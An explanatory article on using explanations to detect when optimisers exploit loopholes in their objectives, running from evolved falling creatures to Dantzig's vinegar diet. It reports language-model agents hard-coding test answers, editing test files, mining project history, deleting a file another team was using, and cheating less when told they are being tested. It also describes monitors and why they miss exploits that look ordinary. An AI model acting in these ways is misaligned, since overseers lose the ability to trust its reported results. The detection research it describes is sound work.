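# Using explanations to detect when an optimiser exploits a loophole in its objective

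## What a loophole is, and what an explanation adds to a score

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for a solution with a high score. Examples include a linear-programming solver that chooses quantities of food, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds designs, a reinforcement-learning system that adjusts its behaviour to earn reward, and a language-model agent that edits a program until the tests pass. The optimiser's objective is the function it maximises, together with the constraints. People write an objective to stand in for the intended problem, which is the one they actually want solved, but the two rarely match exactly. A loophole is a gap between them that lets a solution score well without solving the intended problem, and an exploit is a solution that owes its score to a loophole. An exploit and a proper solution can have the same score, so we also look at explanations, meaning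 accounts of what earned the score.

In 1994, Karl Sims was trying to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land. They were made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that set the torque at its joints. Sims scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds and bred from the high scorers. He hoped for clever limbs, or something like a snake, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned the large potential energy of their tall bodies into speed, and some somersaulted, which kept the speed going a little longer. Sims closed the loophole by giving every creature time to settle and lose this stored energy before scoring began. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such episodes from the researchers involved, including Sims's account of this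 often-retold case.

The search itself had worked. The creatures did have a high average ground velocity, which is all that Sims had asked for.

### The gap in symbols

Let X be the set of solutions the optimiser may return, f(x) the score of a solution x, and V(x) how well x solves the intended problem. The optimiser looks for

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in X.

V does not appear in that line. Usually nobody has written it down, partly because it includes requirements that seemed too obvious to mention, such as that a creature that can walk should still be moving after ten seconds. An exploit is an x with high f(x) and low V(x). The two functions probably rise together over most of X, or nobody would have picked f, but exploits occur where they diverge.

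A stronger search is more likely to reach those corners. Suppose that one candidate in ten thousand is an exploit, and that every exploit outscores every proper solution. A search that tries n candidates at random and keeps the best one returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. That is about 1% with a hundred candidates, 63% with ten thousand, and above 99.99% with a hundred thousand. Real optimisers build on whatever has scored well so far, which can make them more likely to find an exploit than random sampling. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting the measure is often simpler than doing the task. A tower, for example, doesn't need the coordination between limbs that a gait requires.

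This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes how this typically happens in reinforcement learning, where an exploit is usually called a reward hack. The system trains on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. At first both rewards rise. Then the true reward collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising. The paper also cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in only five, so an imperfect objective doesn't always lead to reward hacking.

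Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms strictly higher than another, the first set is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic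 (worth 1 to the owner) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Small changes in the numbers can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it still scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Their main theorem is that if the available policies include every stochastic policy (every rule that picks actions with certain probabilities), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Two non-constant reward functions that rank policies differently will disagree about some small shift in how the agent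 divides its time, and the agent can make that shift when all stochastic policies are available. For a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable pairs in which neither reward function is constant and the two rank policies differently.

The theorem establishes that some step would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but not that an optimiser will take it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a later definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average traffic speed correlates with short commutes. Reward hacking then means doing worse than the base policy by the true reward, and the proxy is hackable if its own best policy does so: J_true(π_proxy) < J_true(π_base). Under this definition, "low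 V" means lower than what the base policy already achieved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which builds on this definition, describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

But using either definition to detect a loophole requires computing the true reward. Experimenters can do that in a test environment where they wrote the true reward themselves, but not when the objective was the best statement of the problem that anyone had.

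### Where the gap can lie

The simplest loophole is wrong data in a correct formula. George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, encountered this when a faulty entry in a food table affected the diet his computer chose for him.

A missing constraint leaves X too large. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that designed a lens system that beat the designs an earlier study had identified as probably optimal by a factor of two. The system met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit thickness.

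When a simulator computes the score, the optimiser can also exploit the simulator's errors. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, because the simulator's approximate integration went wrong at high speeds and the accumulated errors propelled them. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search but got almost perfect scores nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

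Tests check only some properties of an answer. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution, a faulty sorting program and tests of whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. Language-model agents also exploit gaps in tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found agents passing a coding benchmark by looking up later versions of the code they had to fix.

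Another kind of loophole is an accidental regularity, which is harder to see because every part of the evaluator may be correct. The evaluator is whatever computes the score, whether data, a simulator, a test suite or a reward model. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation, so that the networks could not evolve with the answer built in. But they always alternated food and poison. The successful networks reversed their response after each reward or punishment, regardless of what the object was. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

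These kinds overlap. The falling creatures could count as a case of missing constraints, since nothing limited their height, or of incomplete tests, since ten seconds is too short to tell falling from walking. For detection, the exact label matters less than the range of places where a gap can occur. Several of these loopholes would not have shown up however often someone reread the formula for f.

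### What an explanation adds

Ellefsen and his colleagues discovered the alternation by looking at the networks. The best ones had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensory input, which would be strange for networks that had learned to recognise poisonous mushrooms. The score did not reveal the alternation, because a network that learned about mushrooms and one that merely alternated could both eat the right things.

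For finding loopholes, an explanation of a solution is an account of the basis of its score, meaning the features or steps without which it would lose the score. The wider literature uses the word more loosely. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a tool to help people understand certain aspects of a model or an algorithm, which need not capture its full behaviour. The paper distinguishes this from interpretability, a person's ability to follow a decision process without outside help. People can follow a small decision tree this way, but they have to rely on explanations for a large neural network.

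An attribution explains a result by giving each input, variable or term a share of the credit. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the problem or the input that would change the result. To illustrate both, suppose two of Sims's creatures have equal scores (the numbers are invented). One is a stiff tower 20 metres tall. When it falls, its centre of mass moves from 10 metres above its foot to the ground 10 metres to the side, so its average ground velocity over 10 seconds is 1 metre per second. The other is a low creature that crawls 10 metres in the same time and also scores 1.

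Both creatures score 1, but for different reasons. An attribution between the energy stored in the starting posture and the work of the joints credits the tower's entire score to the stored energy and the crawler's to the joints. The creatures also differ under counterfactuals. If both settle before the clock starts, the tower's score drops to 0 and the crawler's stays at 1. If the trial lasts twenty seconds, the tower averages only 0.5 because it has no further to fall, while the crawler still averages 1.

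All this depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the result. Locking the tower's joints doesn't change its score, so an observer who says it moves fast because of its long body and well-timed joints is half wrong, though the explanation might seem plausible. Researchers already have checks of this type for machine-learning models. *The intersection of Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2022), a short position paper, suggests adapting them to optimised solutions by measuring how a solution's quality changes after removing what the explanation identified.

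Even with a faithful explanation, someone must judge whether the score was achieved in the intended way. "The score came from the creature's initial height" counts against the tower only because Sims wanted locomotion. That standard comes from the intended problem, which nobody fully wrote down. The hope is that people can recognise a wrong basis for a score when they see one, even if they could not have listed all the wrong ones in advance. This seems reasonable for towers and 20-metre lenses, but less obviously so for a solution whose proper basis nobody knows.

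### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal to use explanations against loopholes also comes from the 2022 position paper. The paper covers evolutionary computation, the family of methods that includes Sims's algorithm, and its section on motivation lists reasons why users of these methods might want explanations. One reason is validity. According to the paper, optimisers only optimise the function they have, so explaining why the algorithm chose a solution might help people know whether it solves the actual problem or whether "it just exploits an error or loophole in the problem's definition".

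The paper gives two other motivations for explanations that are also relevant here. First, evolved solutions tend to carry artefacts that have no effect on their quality, and an explanation could separate the characteristics that matter from those that arose by chance. Otherwise, a reviewer may worry about an odd-looking feature that doesn't affect the score and overlook the one that produces it. Second, people have preferences that they never put into the objective. One of the paper's examples is a driver who likes a certain route because it ends near his house. If an explanation shows which characteristics the score depends on, the people who own the problem can adjust the rest to suit such preferences.

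Zhou and colleagues restate the idea in one bullet point of their 2024 roadmap for the field. Their wording is firmer, with "can reveal" in place of the earlier paper's "might help us know". Their scope is also wider, because they put spurious relationships in data next to errors in the problem definition, which brings in trained models as well as optimised solutions. In both papers, the claim that explanations can reveal loopholes is a sensible conjecture, offered as a reason for doing research on explanations. Neither paper tests the claim, for example by taking a problem with a known loophole, explaining the winning solution and checking whether a reader of the explanation would catch the exploit.

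### How often current AI agents cheat

The conjecture matters more now than it did when exploits were mostly a nuisance in research simulations. Language-model agents write and run software as routine work, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or attack the tests themselves.

The most recent broad measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan opened in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more results from the ranking,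 including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be noise. The order among the leaders is less certain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is somewhat broader than an exploit in the strict sense. It covers tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, but also crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache that deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and filed no report.

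Low rates may understate the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants, so a clean record may partly mean that the tasks were easy to solve honestly. Models may also behave differently when they see signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 into an environment built to tempt it, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and the author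 calls it very tentative.

Counting exploits requires finding them first. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and mark any point where the agent broke the rules or went outside the scope of its task. The institute checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

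## Deciding what a proper solution should rely on, and which solutions to examine

UK AISI's monitor can mark where an agent broke the rules because people wrote the rules down first. Similarly, a person reading an explanation of an optimised solution needs a statement of what a proper solution should rely on, which they can compare with what this solution's score depends on.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward function as misspecified when the policy an agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. It is probably best to write those expectations down before anyone sees the winning solution, because a high score and a fluent explanation can make almost anything it relies on look reasonable.

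### A list to write before the search

Suppose a workshop has one technician, an eight-hour day and four repairs. A hospital pump takes four hours and has to be ready by the end of hour 4. A drill and a saw take one hour each, a mower takes two, and all three can wait until the end of the day. The manager asks a solver for the schedule with the shortest average wait, counting from the start of the day until the technician begins each repair on the schedule. Before running it, the manager writes this list:

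| What to write down | For the workshop |
|---|---|
| Inputs that must matter | How long each repair takes and when it is due |
| Terms that should carry the score | The pump's deadline, and only then short waits |
| Changes that should make no difference | Renaming the repairs, or splitting one repair over several tickets |
| Trivial solutions that would pass | A schedule with only one repair on it |

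The trivial solution is the easiest to check, because the manager can score it by hand. A schedule with only the drill on it has an average wait of zero, which is the lowest possible. So the manager adds a constraint that all four repairs must appear.

The solver now returns drill, saw, mower, pump. The waits are 0, 1, 2 and 4 hours, an average of 1.75 hours. The pump is ready four hours late, but starting with it would raise the average wait to 3.75 hours. A faithful explanation is that the solver put the shortest repairs first. Although that sounds like good workshop practice, it fails the list's requirement that due times matter, since moving the pump's deadline from hour 4 to hour 8 leaves the schedule unchanged.

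Another fault is that splitting a job into several tickets can change its place in the order, even though the work is the same. If the office logs the pump as four one-hour tickets, the pump moves from last place to joint first, because starting with it gives an average wait of 3 hours over the seven tickets and no other order does better.

The manager could fix the objective by adding a penalty to the average wait for every hour that a repair is late, but the penalty has to be large enough. At half a point per hour, the best schedule still delivers the pump two hours late (a total of 3.25, against 3.75 for starting with the pump). At one point per hour, the best schedule starts with the pump. The list should therefore specify which terms ought to make up most of the score, as well as which terms ought to be included.

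Published objectives with several terms have had faults as plain as the missing deadline, which anyone could spot by reading the one-line objective. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to published work on self-driving cars. One check compares the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would agree that the crash is worse. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total.

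They then calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision before driving scored better than staying parked. None of the nine reward functions set this distance higher than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where that comparison hardly applies. These calculations did not require training a driver.

Any such list is limited to what its writer thought of. A lens designer would have had to imagine a 20-metre lens to rule one out. Entries about what should matter require less foresight than entries about what could go wrong, because a deadline that has no effect on the solution is a warning sign whatever the solver did instead.

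### Fixing the definition before the analysis

Researchers judging many solutions also need a rule for what counts as an exploit, and they may be tempted to adjust it once they see the results. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, registered a definition of an exploit before the analysis. The study tested whether coding agents cheat less when they can report faulty tests. It used nine problems from the benchmark in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), where agents can read and edit the files that test their work. In all nine, the tests reject valid answers or contain wrong data.

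Gomez defines reward hacking by the agent's acts, and counts a run if the agent hard-codes an answer or changes a test file. A language model checked the submitted program for hard-coding, and comparing the test files before and after the run revealed any edits. Reading the tests without editing them doesn't count. Neither does submitting a heuristic solution, which nobody can fully verify is general but which shows no sign of having been built around the tests. Gomez argues that acts are unambiguous, whereas a definition based on outcomes would depend on who judges whether the solutions are correct. The definition also matches the written policy that some of the agents received, which prohibited acts.

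This definition includes many agents that solved the problem. Across the four main conditions, agents edited test files in 95 runs and submitted a correct program in 70 of them. Agents without the policy or the reporting tool hacked in 85 of 360 runs, or 23.6%. If the 30 runs with both an edited test and a correct program were not counted as hacks, the rate would fall to 15.3%. Gomez publishes the breakdown so that readers can make this adjustment. Whether they should depends on what they want to know. An agent that edits a faulty test to accept its correct program has solved the intended problem, but the owner of the tests may still object.

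Excluding heuristic solutions seems a more serious problem for finding loopholes. Gabor and colleagues describe one kind that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones. They classed such programs as misaligned behaviour, but not as reward hacking. On 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted them 20.7% of the time, and three passed even the tests that the agent had never seen. A program that passes because the tests contain few hard inputs gets its score through a loophole, even if the agent never touched a test file.

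### Four exploits that somebody noticed

Explaining every solution often takes too much work, so people usually start with the ones that surprise them. Four cases that Lehman and colleagues collected show how much these surprises can differ.

Feldt became suspicious of his aircraft brakes without studying how they worked, because near-perfect scores had come too soon. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he next suspected the simulator, where the overflowing number was. Any optimiser can automatically record scores and the time taken to reach them, but Feldt also needed a prior opinion about how hard the problem was.

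The thick lens also had a suspiciously good score, but a real improvement could have had one too. The clearer evidence against the design was one of its dimensions, which anyone who looked at the specification could see was absurd.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. An evolutionary algorithm, scored by the physicists' energy model, found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists noticed the impossible arrangement and patched the model, but the next results violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In this case, anyone who knew that atoms cannot overlap could see from the solution itself why it scored well.

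Judging the rock layouts required more expertise, and a reviewer without experience of seismic data might have accepted them. Marc Schoenauer was trying to infer underground geology from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each layout by a standard criterion for how the waves align, and the experimenters were delighted with the scores. An expert then looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and said they could not look like a solution to "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

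Lehman and colleagues conclude that objectives often leave out experts' implicit knowledge, which is a reason to show solutions to an expert as well as to the person who wrote the objective. But we cannot estimate how often surprise reveals an exploit from their collection, because the organisers asked for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submitted, and nobody could submit an exploit they had never noticed.

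### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to automate this suspicion in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, varying neural network size by a factor of at least a hundred. In four of the five cases where reward hacking appeared, the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew.

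In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. With small networks, the self-driving cars merged onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway outnumbered them and kept moving, so average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck. Nobody could have predicted this by extending a trend from the smaller networks.

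Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could flag problematic policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, usually a small network that people had checked. The detector ran an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities the two policies assigned to each action in the same situation. It then converted the differences into an anomaly score.

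They reported the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows two of their detectors, which use different measures of the distance between probability distributions. One takes the mean distance over a run, and the other takes the range.

| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
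|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The mean distance did little better than guessing on the cars that stopped merging, and slightly worse on the COVID task. The range did well on the COVID task, but a user would not know in advance which measure to choose. The percentages also come from very few policies. Six problematic and seven acceptable COVID policies make only 42 pairs, so 45.2% means that the detector ranked 19 of them correctly.

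### Newer ways of choosing

*Correlated Proxies* used some of the same simulations and compared each policy with a base policy, looking at the situations it reaches as well as the actions it chooses. To prevent reward hacking, it penalised departures from the base policy during training. This improved the true reward in every environment, while penalising unusual actions alone was hard to tune in some of them.

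*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that classical anomaly detection is insufficient for language models because exploits no longer show up in simple counts of the states a system visits. A newer tool, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), compares the meaning of actions instead. It splits agents' records into single actions and uses a language model to summarise each one, leaving out details specific to the codebase. It then maps the summaries, placing similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of agents has many more points than the others. A person reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether they are a problem. Researchers group heat maps from image classifiers for a similar purpose.

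This revealed a new loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it searched the project's history, which still contained the original code. When the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. On three benchmarks, reviewers using the tool's ranking would find a confirmed exploit after checking 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 with random sampling.

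Comparison also works between versions of one model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that looks for when a model in training starts to exploit its scoring criteria. The agent samples versions from across training, picks a suspicious behaviour, finds one version without it and a later one with it, and narrows the interval between them. The method worked in three cases, mostly with shortcuts in wording or templates, which are easier to see than shortcuts in substance.

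The evidence is mixed on whether the most capable models deserve the most scrutiny, as the 2022 results might suggest. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model's gap was zero. But Gomez cites an earlier benchmark in which stronger models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks. Both results would make sense if agents mostly turn to loopholes when they cannot do the task honestly. In that case, a reviewer might do better to start with high scores on tasks that seem too hard for the agent.

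### Exploits that look ordinary

All these methods can miss an exploit that doesn't stand out. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses its advantage when every group uses the same exploit, and that an exploit in a single run may not form a visible cluster. A study that examines only programs that pass the visible tests would also miss some exploits, since Gabor and colleagues found agents that hard-coded answers and still failed those tests. They assumed that most unflagged solutions were honest after spot-checking some of them.

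If a language model reads every solution, nobody has to choose which ones to examine, but this works only if the model can recognise an exploit. The best of the six models that Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested in *RH-Detect* reached an AUROC of 96.2% on about 5,000 responses. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many turns than on the other material. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving the official fix from a project's history, the model described the command as "a routine investigation step". It identified the exploit only after reading a report of the problem.

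Examples of known exploits do not reliably help either. Adding six examples to the instructions improved two weaker judges but reduced the share of exploits that GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%, at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on familiar patterns. This is another reason for a list written in advance to describe proper solutions and not just past exploits.

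In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) looked at what a small detector missed when it could see agents' commands and the resulting output but not the agents' reasoning. It caught only about a quarter of the exploits at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the exploits it missed, the agents mostly listed, opened and searched files, as they would in legitimate work.

When an optimiser returns a single design, reviewers have no good reason to wait for something surprising, because they can explain the design however normal it looks. When it returns thousands, they can examine the suspicious ones along with a random sample of unremarkable high scorers, and test anything doubtful that these solutions rely on. Random sampling is slow when exploits are rare. If one in a hundred of the unremarkable high scorers is an exploit, a reviewer needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance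 of including at least one, and still has to recognise it.

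## A worked example: a diet chosen by linear programming

A single solution is easiest to explain in linear programming, where the objective is a weighted sum of quantities and each constraint limits another weighted sum of them. Anyone with the data can calculate exactly how much each quantity added to the objective.

George Dantzig invented the simplex method, the first practical way of solving linear programming problems. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes the method's first large test, a 1947 search for the cheapest adequate diet. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on it and found a diet costing $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already found one costing $39.93 with a clever rule of thumb.

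A few years later Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his food. This time he wanted to feel full on under 1,500 calories a day, whatever the food cost, so he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. He entered data for over 500 foods. The first diet seemed plausible apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so all of its weight counted towards feeling full.

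Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food, and the next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, and the computer added two pounds of bran. When he limited bran too, it substituted two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then put him on a diet of her own, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

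### Round one: a wrong number

A version with three foods is small enough to solve by hand. The figures are illustrative, and a calorie here is a kilocalorie, as on food labels.

| Per 100 g | Calories | Listed water | Dry weight | Dry weight per calorie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 250 | 36 g | 64 g | 0.256 g |
| Vinegar | 20 | 0 g (really 96 g) | 100 g | 5 g |
| Bouillon | 170 | 3 g | 97 g | 0.571 g |

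Let xⱼ be the amount of food j in units of 100 g, dⱼ its dry weight per unit and kⱼ its calories per unit. The problem is to

maximise Σ dⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ kⱼxⱼ ≤ 1,500 and every xⱼ ≥ 0.

With only one limit, the best diet consists entirely of the food with the most dry weight per calorie. The solver returns 7.5 kg of vinegar, with a score of 7,500.

The simplest attribution gives each food its share of the score. Vinegar gets 100%, which is already obvious from the menu. Splitting the score into the objective's two terms is more useful. It gives 7,500 g of weight and 0 g of water, and the water figure must be wrong because vinegar is mostly water.

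The shadow price of a limit is how much the best score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. One more calorie allows another 5 g of vinegar, so the shadow price of a calorie is 5 g. Carbohydrate and protein have about 4 calories per gram and fat about 9, so a calorie should normally add at most a quarter of a gram of dry food. A nutritionist could tell from the shadow price that something was wrong, without seeing the menu.

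The reduced cost of a food is the change in the score from adding one unit of it, after charging for its calories at the shadow price λ:

rⱼ = dⱼ − λkⱼ.

Adding 100 g of bread brings in 64 g of dry weight but uses 250 calories, which displaces 1,250 g of vinegar. Its reduced cost is therefore −1,186 g. For bouillon the figure is −753 g, and for vinegar it is zero. (Some textbooks reverse the signs.)

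A counterfactual explanation is closer to what a reviewer needs. If w is the listed water in 100 g of vinegar, vinegar drops out of the diet when

(100 − w)/20 < 97/170,

which happens once w exceeds about 88.6 g. Anyone who knows that vinegar is more watery than that can identify the error.

However, other counterfactuals are equally true. Vinegar also drops out if its calories rise from 20 to more than 175, or if bouillon's fall from 170 to less than 19.4. Which change is smallest depends on how we compare grams of water with calories, so a reviewer should probably check several counterfactuals against the facts.

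Dantzig's table may also have had the wrong calorie figure for vinegar. Five hundred gallons is about 1,900 litres, which fits under 1,500 calories only if a litre has less than one calorie, whereas real vinegar has around 200. Unless the amount grew in the retelling, the table had this error, and correcting only the water content would not have removed the vinegar. With 40 g of solids per litre, vinegar would still have offered about 50 g of dry weight per calorie at the mistaken figure, far more than bouillon.

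### Rounds two and three: a missing limit

With the water corrected to 96 g, the solver returns 882 g of bouillon, or about 220 cubes of 4 g each. The score is 856.

Every number is now correct, and the counterfactuals support this. For bread to replace the bouillon, the bouillon's water would have to rise from 3 g to more than 56 g per 100 g, or its calories from 170 to more than 379. A stock cube is clearly not more than half water. If no plausible correction to the data removes the odd food, the optimisation problem more likely leaves something out than contains a wrong number.

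The shadow price of 0.571 g per calorie is still more than twice what ordinary food should give, which suggests where to look. The 170 calories in 100 g of bouillon can come from at most 42.5 g of carbohydrate, protein and fat. At least 54 g of the dry weight therefore has no calories, and most of that is salt. The whole diet would contain nearly half a kilogram of salt.

The missing constraint is a limit on salt. It has no shadow price because it isn't in the problem, and changing the existing numbers wouldn't identify it either. A reader can learn from the explanation that the diet scores well because much of its dry weight has no calories, but has to work out the need for a salt limit without its help. Dantzig could also have used the same explanation to anticipate the problem with bran, since much of bran's weight is fibre.

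In round three, a maximum of three cubes leaves room for about 592 g of bread, which accounts for 97% of the score of 390.

| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 7.5 kg vinegar | 882 g bouillon | 592 g bread, 12 g bouillon |
| Score | 7,500 | 856 | 390 |
| Shadow price of a calorie | 5 g | 0.571 g | 0.256 g |
| Reduced cost of bread | −1,186 g | −78.6 g | 0 |
| Reduced cost of vinegar | 0 | −7.4 g | −1.1 g |
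| Reduced cost of bouillon | −753 g | 0 | +53.5 g |

Bouillon's reduced cost is now positive because more bouillon would raise the score, but the limit on cubes prevents it. Each extra cube would add 2.1 g to the score, the shadow price of that limit.

The diet looks almost sensible, but vinegar's reduced cost is close to zero. If the table listed 94 g of water for vinegar instead of 96 g, the solver would replace all the bread with 7.4 kg of vinegar. Two kinds of vinegar could easily differ by that much. Someone who explained only the foods in the diet would miss this, so the reduced costs of the foods left out are worth reading too. Here they suggest that the objective is still a poor measure of feeling full.

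### Where shadow prices mislead

Shadow prices and reduced costs apply only to small enough changes. The NEOS Guide, a reference site on optimisation, gives an example that minimises the cost of a menu of corn, milk and bread with at least 2,000 calories and at most ten servings of each food. The best menu costs $3.15 and has ten servings of milk, ten of bread and about two of corn. According to the reduced costs, an eleventh serving of milk would save 7.3 cents and an eleventh serving of bread would save 11.3 cents, or 18.6 cents together. Raising both maximums by one serving saves only about 16 cents, because the extra milk and bread replace corn and the menu runs out of corn to replace.

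Problems that require whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send, have no shadow prices. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, a software library for explaining solved optimisation problems, compared what six software packages return when a user asks for one. Five gave an error or no value. The solver HiGHS returned 0.0, which a user could take to mean that the constraint doesn't matter.

The usual substitute is to remove a constraint and solve again. In one of Fellahi's examples, a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines at a minimum cost of 43. Two of the lines are at capacity and the third has room to spare, yet removing the third line's limit lowers the cost to 41. In a whole-number problem, then, a limit can affect the solution even when the solution doesn't reach it, so a reviewer who checks only the tight limits could miss the one responsible.

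Ordinary linear programs can also have several valid sets of shadow prices for the same best score. On a standard test problem, three solvers agreed on the score to four decimal places but assigned different shadow prices to the constraints. Two of them gave one constraint a price of −2.27, and the third gave it zero. A single solver's report therefore can't reliably identify a faulty constraint. Removing the constraint and solving again is slower, but the resulting best score doesn't depend on the solver.

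### Three kinds of counterfactual

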